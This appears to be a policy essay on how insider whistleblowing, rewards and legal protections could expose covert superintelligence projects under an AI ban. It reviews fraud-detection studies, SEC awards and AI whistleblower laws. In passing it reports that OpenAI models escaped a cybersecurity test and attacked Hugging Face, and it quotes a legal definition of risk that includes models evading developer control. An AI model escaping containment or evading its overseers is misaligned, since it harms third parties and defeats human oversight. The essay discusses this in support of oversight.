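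Waiting longer also adds less to the chance of a report than it does in the simple model. If a project with 500 insiders has run for two years without a report, the chance that it is fully silenced has risen from 40 to 64 per cent. The chance of a report in the next two years is only 22 per cent, even though the same people are working the same number of hours.

The UN's experience in Iraq suggests that this kind of shared silence is real. About a quarter of the requests for private interviews eventually succeeded, but the first 28 people asked all initially refused. If each had independently had a one-in-four chance of agreeing, all 28 would have refused only about once in 3,000 tries.

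Besides fear, insiders may all stay silent because they don't know they can report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) describes a dramatic increase in tips to the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and low awareness may explain why such programmes start slowly. An inspectorate could raise awareness fairly cheaply in countries where it can advertise.

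Shared experiences can also make insiders more likely to report. Scher and colleagues argue that people working on a secret project may themselves be worried about superintelligence. If managers let everyone see a frightening test result, it could raise everyone's report rate in the same week.

### Loyal staff, and waiting for someone else

A project's leaders choose whom to hire, so its insiders are not a random sample. Suppose one in ten suitable people would report at a rate of 1 per cent a year and the other nine never would. The average rate is still 0.1 per cent, and a random team of 500 still has a 63 per cent chance of producing a report in two years. But if the leaders can identify and reject nine in ten of the potential whistleblowers, only about five remain on the team, and the chance falls to 10 per cent, the same as for a random team of 50.

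The leaders of a small team can pick people they have known for years. As the team grows, they have to accept people they know less well, so each member's chance of reporting (p) tends to rise with the number of insiders (N). The simple model therefore understates how much expanding the team raises the chance of a report.

Anyone a covert project tries to recruit could report it, including people who turn down the offer. Scher suggests sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for such a project to catch researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to rent or sell their chips. If these stings were well known, a researcher who received a genuine offer might suspect a trap and report the offer to protect themselves.

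Large teams have a different weakness as a source of reports, since each person may hope that somebody else will speak. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every insider would gain a benefit b if the project were exposed, and whoever reports it pays a smaller cost c. An insider will be torn between speaking and waiting when c equals b multiplied by the chance that none of the others speaks. If all N insiders reason this way and choose alike, the chance that nobody reports is

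P(no report) = (c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

If the cost is half the benefit, a lone insider always reports. With two insiders the chance of a report is 75 per cent, with ten it is 54 per cent, and with 500 it is 50 per cent. More insiders make a report less likely, the reverse of what the simple model predicts.

People are unlikely to calculate precisely how far they can rely on others to report, and they can do so only if they know that others share the secret. Compartmentalisation may therefore backfire on a project's leaders, because an engineer who believes that nobody else outside the leadership has seen the training logs can't expect a colleague to report the violation. An inspectorate could encourage the same sense of responsibility by telling people that it needs their report even if others have probably sent one.

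### How soon would a covert AI project come to light?

Published estimates cover how long a covert project would need in more detail than how soon someone would report it. The most specific comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 the group released Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips and limit how capable AI systems may become. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, reports the group's calculation that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China secretly used the other 1.5 per cent to build the most dangerous AI it could, the group calculates that it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and gain a decisive advantage.

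The estimate assumes that each country lets the other's auditors into its data centres and chip factories, and that every new chip goes to a monitored site. The starting figure may also be too low. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are untraceable, which is 5 per cent of the 20.2 million they count and more than three times the share in Plan A. A project with that many chips would presumably finish sooner. Better algorithms would also speed it up, and Astral Codex Ten warns that such deals would become impossible once ordinary academic hardware could train a dangerous system.

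If a covert project needed ten years, a team of 200 insiders would accumulate 2,000 person-years. At the illustrative rate, that gives an 86 per cent chance of a report, or 52 per cent if there is a 40 per cent chance that no insider would ever report. If insiders act independently, the chance is 39 per cent at Grimes's highest rate and below 1 per cent at his lowest. Limiting chips makes whistleblowing more useful because a slower project gives insiders more time to report it.

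Nobody has a comparable estimate for all detection methods combined. Koopmanschap and Barten think whistleblower programmes could help find hidden data centres, but say the smallest site governments could detect depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve, which is hard to judge from public information. Baker and colleagues give no probability for their whistleblower layer.

Most forecasts of exposure estimate whether a secret will eventually come out, but a ban needs violations to come out before the project succeeds. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. A covert AI project that could finish in two years would not have to stay hidden for 25. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, similarly notes that the reasons for expecting a big secret to come out eventually don't show that it will come out quickly, because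 conspirators have incentives to keep quiet and investigations take time.

### Smaller teams and slower projects

The risk of exposure might stop a project before it starts. Suppose its leaders expect to gain V if they finish in secret and lose C if someone exposes them in time. They will go ahead only if the chance of exposure is below V/(V + C). If the gain and loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance is enough to deter them. If the gain is three times the loss, it takes a 75 per cent chance. Leaders who expect superintelligence to give them control of the world would accept a very high chance of exposure, while those who think it might kill them have little reason to start.

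People deciding whether to start a banned project don't know how likely insiders are to report it, so their decision depends on how likely they believe it is. A few well-publicised reports could deter them even if most insiders would stay silent.

Leaders who go ahead anyway will want fewer people. Grimes thought conspiracies probably stay secret because few people know about them, not because their members are unusually discreet. Ross accepts that the argument from leaks can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit. But a smaller team lowers the chance of a report only if the work doesn't take proportionately longer. The table compares four hypothetical projects at the illustrative report rate. The last column adds a 10 per cent chance each year that someone outside the project discovers it, for example through intelligence work.

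| Insiders | Years needed | Person-years | Chance of an insider report | Chance of discovery by any route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 63% | 70% |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 18% | 34% |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 33% | 56% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 63% | 87% |

If a project would take 500 people two years but 100 people ten years, using the smaller team doesn't reduce the chance that a whistleblower reports it, and it gives outsiders eight more years to find the project. A smaller team is much better for secrecy if progress depends mainly on chips, because dismissing most of the staff then delays the project only slightly. The leaders' best choice is the smallest team that can make full use of the available chips, chosen from the people they trust most.

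Cutting the team would still help the ban if it slowed the project. A government that cut its team from 500 to 100 and took four years instead of two would halve its risk of an insider report, but the rest of the world would gain two years to find the project or learn how to make superintelligence safe. AI systems that replace researchers weaken this effect because they let leaders cut the team without slowing the project.

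## What moves insiders to report, and do rewards help?

The chance that somebody exposes a covert project depends heavily on the report rate, and an inspectorate could try to raise that rate by paying for reports. No treaty has included such payments. Most of the evidence on rewards is about fraud in the United States, and much of it concerns the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army.

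### Who exposes corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who first brought it to light. They credit the exposure of the energy company Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

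The companies themselves revealed about a third of the frauds, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the rest, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13 per cent, auditors about 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) only 7 per cent. Employees had an advantage because they came across the evidence in their normal work, while the SEC had to look for it.

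Employees played a bigger role in a much larger collection of cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories, all investigated by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits did. Employees sent 55 per cent of the tips, so employee tips uncovered nearly a quarter of the cases. Customers and vendors sent almost a third of the tips, which is encouraging for an inspectorate that hopes to hear from chip dealers and electricians.

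But these were mostly frauds against the employer, so the person who reported one was usually helping the boss. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor. On a covert AI project, the supervisor would already know and would want to keep it quiet. ACFE also found that frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, while frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months. The second figure is more relevant to a project that its own leaders are hiding, and a project that needed two years would be almost finished after 23 months.

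### The frauds that nobody found

Both studies, like the list of exposed weapons programmes, leave out the secrets nobody discovered. To estimate what share of all frauds insiders expose, researchers need to know how many frauds stay hidden.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to do this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. About a fifth of large American public companies used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal they all had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched their accounts for the next disaster. The researchers assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies beforehand, and looked only at frauds that had begun before the scrutiny did. If the extra scrutiny found every fraud, then

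detection rate = share of ordinary companies caught ÷ share of Andersen's clients caught

For example, if 2 per cent of ordinary companies and 6 per cent of Andersen's clients were found to have cheated, the normal detection rate would be one in three. The researchers' best estimate is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some fraud. Their estimates range from 29 to 52 per cent, depending on the definition of fraud.

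Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how often employees expose fraud. Employees exposed 27 of the 216 known cases, or about 12 per cent. If only a third of frauds become known, employees expose about four in every hundred. The studies define fraud somewhat differently, and the real figure could be higher if employees' internal complaints led some companies to confess. The estimate is still far below the share in the survey of fraud examiners, where employees' tips uncovered nearly a quarter of the cases.

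### Do rewards bring more reports?

The False Claims Act, the modern version of the 1863 law, lets private individuals sue anyone who defrauded the American government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. This makes exposing fraud much more profitable in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, than in most other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14 per cent of the frauds in other industries. The gap remained after accounting for how heavily each industry was regulated and how hierarchical its companies were.

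This difference is striking, but the percentages imply only about 20 healthcare cases, and employees exposed fewer than ten of them. Healthcare workers might also be more willing to report for reasons the researchers could not measure, such as professional ethics.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) had far more cases and a better way to isolate the effect of money. It studied 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012. During this time, rulings by three federal appeals courts raised the likely rewards in their own parts of the country. One ruling, for instance, let whistleblowers win more than the damages they had first claimed. Because the rulings did not bind courts elsewhere, the researchers could compare the affected districts with the others.

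Whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits where rewards had risen. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average case, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was more valuable. The share of cases that the department joined rose by about 3 per cent, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, both shares should have fallen. The researchers also found no drop in the share of whistleblowers who told their employer first.

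A rise of 6.9 per cent would do little to expose a covert project. At the illustrative report rate of 0.1 per cent a year, it would raise the chance that a team of 500 produces a report within two years from 63 to only 66 per cent. However, the rulings increased rewards that were already large, and introducing rewards where none exist might do much more. The healthcare comparison hints at a threefold difference, and tripling the report rate would raise the chance of a report from a team of 50 over the same period from 10 to 26 per cent.

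Rewards may also prevent some violations. Research by Heemin Lee, summarised by the University of Chicago's business school, suggests that state versions of the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent. The SEC's reward programme had a similar effect. But leaders who expect superintelligence to give them control of the world are probably harder to deter than executives who want to meet a profit forecast.

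### Can money weaken moral motives?

Spagnolo and Nyreröd review the evidence from experiments and real programmes in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and call it "rather encouraging". But some experiments give reasons for caution. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel asked more than 2,000 employees about imaginary cases of misconduct, varying the rewards, duties and protections. Offering money sometimes made people less willing to report, particularly when the misconduct was serious enough that they already felt obliged to act. People who would have reported out of conscience may not want to look as though they did it for the money.

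Many insiders would see secret work on superintelligence as that kind of misconduct. An inspectorate could avoid some of the damage by describing payments as compensation for what an informant stands to lose, and by letting people refuse them. This would suit countries such as Britain and Australia, where opponents of reward programmes have long objected to paying informants at all. But Feldman and Lobel, like Evan in 1958, asked people what they would do, and their respondents had nothing at stake.

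False reports are the other worry. *Whistleblower protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which easily available protection led to more true reports and more false ones. The false reports gave participants playing prosecutors less reason to investigate, which made misconduct safer. Basing protection on the facts rather than on the employee's claimed beliefs reduced these problems. With rewards, the inspectorate can guard against false reports by paying only after it has confirmed the violation.

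In the real fraud cases, higher rewards don't seem to have led to many more bad claims. Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than in other industries. Most claims still fail, though. Dey and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of the lawsuits whose court papers they examined ended in a settlement.

### What whistleblowers lose

In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 17 of the 27 employees who exposed frauds publicly identified themselves. Of those 17, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many said they would not do it again. The three whose lawsuits had paid out received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but they had waited between five and ten years.

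Some of the 17 had motives besides money and conscience. About a third seem to have wanted to avoid liability for the fraud, and nearly as many were suing over their own dismissal. A ban could encourage those who fear liability by offering immunity to members of a covert project who report it. Inspectors can use information from people with mixed motives as long as it is true.

Insiders who want payment may look for other ways to profit from what they know if no official programme offers a reward. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, started betting against the company's shares but stopped when he realised that this was insider trading. He then took his information to an investor, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, but got only a small consulting contract. An engineer who tried to sell news of a covert AI project might find a more generous buyer, such as a rival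 state that wanted to copy the project.

The results of the larger study by Dey and colleagues are less bleak. According to the employees' lawsuits, companies fired more than a third of them, harassed about 16 per cent and threatened about 10 per cent, and only 21 per cent suffered no retaliation. But of 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could follow online, 52 per cent moved to a job that was as good or better. Whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6 per cent lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of about $6,500 a year. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years.

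These figures probably make whistleblowing look safer than it is. The researchers could not see people's incomes, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The 89 people with online profiles may also have been the ones whose careers went well.

### How the SEC programme works

The SEC's programme is a closer model for an inspectorate than the False Claims Act, because the whistleblower sends in information and leaves the legal case to the regulator. To qualify for a reward, a person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. It raises the percentage if the information was especially important or the person helped investigators, and lowers it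 if the person took part in the violation or waited unreasonably long to report it.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records awards of over $255 million to 47 people, an average of $5.4 million each. The next year, 48 people received more than $60 million, about $1.3 million each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The decline seems to have continued in fiscal year 2026. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the regulator rejected all 24 claims it decided that quarter. Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) reports that by August total payments were slightly up on 2025, but the average award was the smallest in the programme's history.

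Insiders must decide whether to risk reporting years before they learn how much they will be paid, so a programme that becomes less generous may deter future informants as well as disappoint past ones. Most claims also fail. In 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people, nearly six times as many as it paid.

It also received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The regulator can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. Rotblat feared that a government might swamp the inspectorate with false reports. If two people can nearly double the number of tips a large regulator receives, a government hiding a violation could easily do the same.

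### What one award is worth to an AI researcher

Suppose a researcher at a leading AI company tells the SEC that her employer has lied to investors about its safety testing. The SEC fines the company $15 million and collects $12 million. Her award must be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. Because the upper limit is below $5 million, the rules presume that she will get the maximum if she reported promptly, helped the investigators and took no part in the deception. She receives $3.6 million, before tax and lawyers' fees.

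Suppose she earned $1 million a year and held $6 million in unvested shares, which she would lose if she left within three years. These figures are invented, and pay at AI companies varies enormously. If the company fired her and she needed two years to find another job, she would lose $2 million in pay and the $6 million in shares. The award would cover less than half of that $8 million. For her to break even, the SEC would need to collect about $27 million if her award were 30 per cent of the total, or $80 million if it were 10 per cent. If she thought she had an even chance of winning an award, both figures would double.

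A cooling technician who earned $80,000 a year and held no shares would lose $160,000 over the same two years, and the same award would repay him more than 20 times over. Rewards are therefore much more likely to persuade technicians, suppliers and office staff than the researchers who understand the project best. Reports from ordinary employees can still be valuable. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, these employees filed 59 per cent of the cases brought by staff, and their settlements averaged about $17 million, compared with $23 million for senior managers.

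The researcher's shares also give her a reason to want the company to succeed. If a covert project belonged to a private company, its staff might own part of what they expected to become the most valuable technology in history. No plausible reward would be worth more than those shares to someone who believed the project would succeed, but the shares would be worth much less to someone who expected the ban to hold or feared that the project would kill them.

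### Who pays when a state breaks the treaty?

The SEC pays every award from a fund filled with money collected from companies and people who broke the law, so taxpayers pay nothing. This works because American courts can make companies pay, and when they can't, the whistleblower gets no money. In September 2025 the SEC recognised one person who had helped its staff understand a complicated set of transactions and saved them a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money.

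This could easily be the normal result under a superintelligence ban. A private company that broke the treaty might pay a fine to its own government, which could pass some of it on to the informant, but a state running a covert project would probably deny everything and pay nothing. Szilard wanted the accused government to pay the informant directly, which has the same weakness.

The treaty's members could instead pay into a fund in advance and offer a fixed sum for any report that led inspectors to a covert project. This need not be expensive. A project with 10,000 H100s would have spent roughly $310 million on them at 2025 prices, so a $10 million reward would be about 3 per cent of that. The SEC's fund held $318 million at the end of its 2025 financial year, enough for more than 30 such rewards.

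A fixed sum would also remove an incentive to delay. Penalties for fraud tend to grow with the fraud, so someone who expects a percentage may gain by waiting. The SEC tries to counter this by reducing awards for delay, as it did eight times in 2025. Under a ban, that rule could do harm, because an engineer who had hesitated for a year would have less to gain from reporting just as the project was becoming most dangerous. It would be better to pay a bonus for early reports and keep the basic reward the same however late the report comes.

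The SEC reduced another four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Most researchers on a covert project would have taken part in the violation, and an inspectorate that penalised them for this would discourage its best witnesses. But if it paid them in full, someone could help build a banned system and then get rich by reporting it. Governments could reward everyone except the project's leaders, because only they could have stopped the project without outside help.

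Money can replace a salary, but it can't get someone out of prison or protect parents who stay behind. Chang, the Taiwanese informant, said the CIA's promise to keep him safe was the most important reason for his decision. In a country that treats reporting as treason, a payment from abroad might even make things worse, because prosecutors could present it as proof that the informant was a foreign agent. The inspectorate would probably do more good by spending part of the fund on moving informants and their families before it announced anything.

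### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

A smaller version of this idea could operate without a treaty. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls. As introduced, the bill would follow the SEC's approach and pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information led to.

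American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal export. A shipment of 400 H100s would be worth about $12.5 million at 2025 prices, so the maximum fine would be $25 million, of which the informant could receive between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. That would be a fortune to a warehouse worker or a shipping clerk. Their task is also easier than that of an insider who reports restricted research, since they only have to recognise that a crate of chips is going to the wrong place.

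The scheme's weakness is again that fines can be hard to collect. Smugglers can work through shell companies that own almost nothing and disappear once the chips are delivered, leaving no fine to share. The scheme would work better against established sellers and server makers, which have assets in the United States and reputations to lose.

Rewards like these would help a later ban by exposing some of the routes a covert project could use to get chips. They would also give officials practice in checking reports about AI hardware, and workers in the industry some reason to trust that informants get paid. They would not expose a government using chips it had bought legally, or a small team doing restricted research on the small number of chips that anyone is allowed to keep.

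### What AI employees have already done

Employees of AI companies have been unusually willing to criticise their employers in public. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said the company was putting products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to sign its exit agreement, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. In July 2026, AI employees raised their concerns in a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans.

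The resignations are stronger evidence than the letter, because the people who resigned gave up something valuable. Signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice, and people can feel safer signing when they know colleagues have. The resignations suggest that some researchers would not need a reward, and that lost pay and shares hardly matter to a few of them.

But warning the public about AI in general is very different from exposing a secret project. People who resign and explain why are mostly giving their opinion of work the public already knows about. They don't have to hand over evidence, and a country that respects free speech won't imprison them for speaking. A member of a covert project would have to reveal its location or methods, perhaps under threat of prosecution, and might have to do so while still working there.

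Resignation can reduce the chance of a report, because the people most troubled by a project lose their access to it when they leave, and those who remain are more comfortable with the work. Rotblat left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience but told the public nothing while the work continued. An inspectorate might do better to persuade such people to contact it before they resign.

Public protests would also help the leaders of a covert project screen recruits, because anyone who had signed a letter or resigned in protest would be easy to identify and exclude. The inspectorate would then have to rely on insiders who had never objected publicly. Some of them will have private doubts, and others will develop doubts once they see what they are building, but nobody can estimate how many from the behaviour of those who spoke out. The open critics could still help if recruiters approached their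 friends, or if former colleagues who had stopped publishing confided in them.

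## Which laws protect AI employees who report?

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have permanently forbidden him to disparage OpenAI. His refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, but the company backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the law had offered him very little help.

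That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that AI employees needed new protections.

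The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected workers one industry at a time, often after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's reward programme, followed the 2008 financial crisis. Employees of a publicly traded AI company may be able to use Sarbanes-Oxley if they report securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous would therefore have to argue that the company had misled its shareholders. Most state laws also protect only reports of illegality, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception.

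A ban on superintelligence would narrow this gap, because the project most worth reporting would itself be illegal. But an insider might want to speak up before anyone has broken the ban, for example when managers start buying chips through shell companies, or might be unsure whether an experiment counts as restricted research. A law that protects warnings about danger as well as reports of crimes would make it safer to speak up in both cases.

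### California's law and the bill in Congress

California passed the first American law to deal specifically with AI whistleblowers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It matters more than most state laws because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California. The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced with five colleagues from both parties.

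| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not yet passed |
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of the law | Violations of federal law connected with AI, failures to respond to a danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
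| How serious the danger must be | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | "Substantial and specific" |
| Who can receive a report | Regulators, the Attorney General and managers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
| Contracts that forbid reporting | Companies may not adopt or enforce them | They cannot remove an employee's rights under the Act |

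California's definition of a covered employee leaves out most of the people who might notice a covert project, because their jobs do not normally involve assessing safety risks. These people include engineers who keep training runs going, data-centre technicians, and accountants who pay for undeclared chips.

The danger threshold is also hard to apply to a model that is still in training. Under the definitions that FindLaw reproduces, a catastrophic risk has to involve a model helping someone create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A secret attempt to build superintelligence could well lead to a model evading control, but the employee would have to foresee more than 50 casualties, or a billion dollars of damage, from a system that had not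 yet done anything.

The California legislature considered broader protection, but late concessions limited the law to selected safety staff, as San Francisco Public Press reports in *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Opponents had strongly objected to the earlier whistleblower provisions. In a September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly noted that amendments had gone into print late the week before, so some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

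The public still can't tell who asked for the narrower definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the end-of-session rush, and his office said it could not name the people and organisations involved. The records that the newspaper obtained from the legislature contained letters from dozens of organisations but did not show who made the request.

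The July 2025 draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or injuries, according to *INSIDE AI #16*, a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises employees of AI companies. While other changes weakened the bill, the final law halved that number. However, it counts only serious injuries. The lower number makes no difference to most employees, because the law's special protections don't apply to them at any threshold.

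Other employees may still have some protection when they report that a company has broken SB 53 itself. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law's safety duties are binding, so a company that ignores them breaks the law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. An accountant who discovered that a large developer had lied about such a risk could therefore report an ordinary violation of state law, even though she isn't a covered employee.

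SB 53 also has some features that an inspectorate would want in any national law. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* reports that it forbids companies from adopting or enforcing contracts that prevent protected disclosures. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public-records requests, so a company cannot use one to find out who reported it. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with requiring a secure reporting channel and workplace notices of employees' rights.

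### What counts as a substantial and specific danger?

Grassley's bill would protect many more people and let them report a danger even if nobody had broken a law. Its "substantial and specific danger" standard comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not read that standard as requiring employees to wait for a catastrophe. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to California's law because it covers more workers and more kinds of disclosure.

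Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test. If an employee had noticed beforehand that the test environment was unsafe and told the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. They would have a much stronger claim under the bill, because they could describe a particular weakness and who it might harm. A general fear that AI will end badly would probably not be specific enough.

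Strictly, the bill protects reports that a company has failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. An employee who went to a regulator before managers had time to act might have to argue that the company had already failed to respond. But the employee needs only a reasonable belief that it had. That standard would also be useful under a ban defined by capability, because an engineer can have good reason to think that a half-trained model will exceed the limit without being able to prove it.

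If an employer retaliated, the employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department took more than 180 days to reach a final decision, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs.

The researcher in the earlier example lost $2 million in pay and $6 million in unvested shares when her company fired her. Doubling her lost pay would give her $4 million. If the court restored the shares as well, she would end up about $2 million better off than if she had kept quiet. If it decided that shares in a private company were too speculative to value, she would be $4 million worse off. The bill does not specify which the court should do. It also offers no rewards, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections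 For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes.

An employee dismissed after reporting would also have to show why she lost her job. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The bill makes such disputes easier for employees by adopting the rules of proof from a law that protects airline workers. An employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

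### Will Congress pass it?

Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The original bill already covered independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding contractors.

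In late September, Grassley tried to speed up his bill by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Congress had not settled the final text of the defence bill by 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties were pushing to add limits on chip exports.

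Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. If the defence bill leaves out the amendment, supporters will probably have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. The change of control will not necessarily hurt the proposal, since half of its original sponsors are Democrats.

Broader AI bills have also included whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues regard one bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, as a partial step forward. Semafor reported that a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would protect whistleblowers but also override state laws on model development for three years. Depending on how courts read such a clause, employees could gain federal protection but lose some of what California gives them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)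 reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. By November, Trahan was reworking it to override only state laws that were less strict, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

### What would the federal bill leave out?

Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the federal proposals. All three authors want stronger laws, and one of them, Koch, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, but readers can check most of their criticisms against the text of Grassley's bill.

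The bill would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement to take away an employee's rights, but it would not punish the company for making employees sign one. Employees often don't know that such an agreement is unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which found that these agreements discourage reporting anyway. In finance, SEC Rule 21F-17 already prohibits companies from imposing agreements that obstruct reports to the SEC, even if nobody stays silent because of them. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

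California's ban on adopting such contracts is closer to the SEC's rule than Grassley's federal bill is. But California's law protects only a small group of staff, while Grassley's bill would protect nearly everyone on the payroll. A good national law would combine California's ban with the bill's wider coverage.

The bill also does not cover people whom no company pays. Academics and independent researchers test AI models for dangerous behaviour, often through accounts that the developer can close at any time. A company could cut off a tester who found something embarrassing, and this would not count as retaliation under the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also worry about evaluators whom companies contract to test their models. They note that the bill may not protect employees who report violations of state AI laws, because it mentions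 only federal law. An employee who revealed that a company had broken SB 53 might have to rely on California's protections alone.

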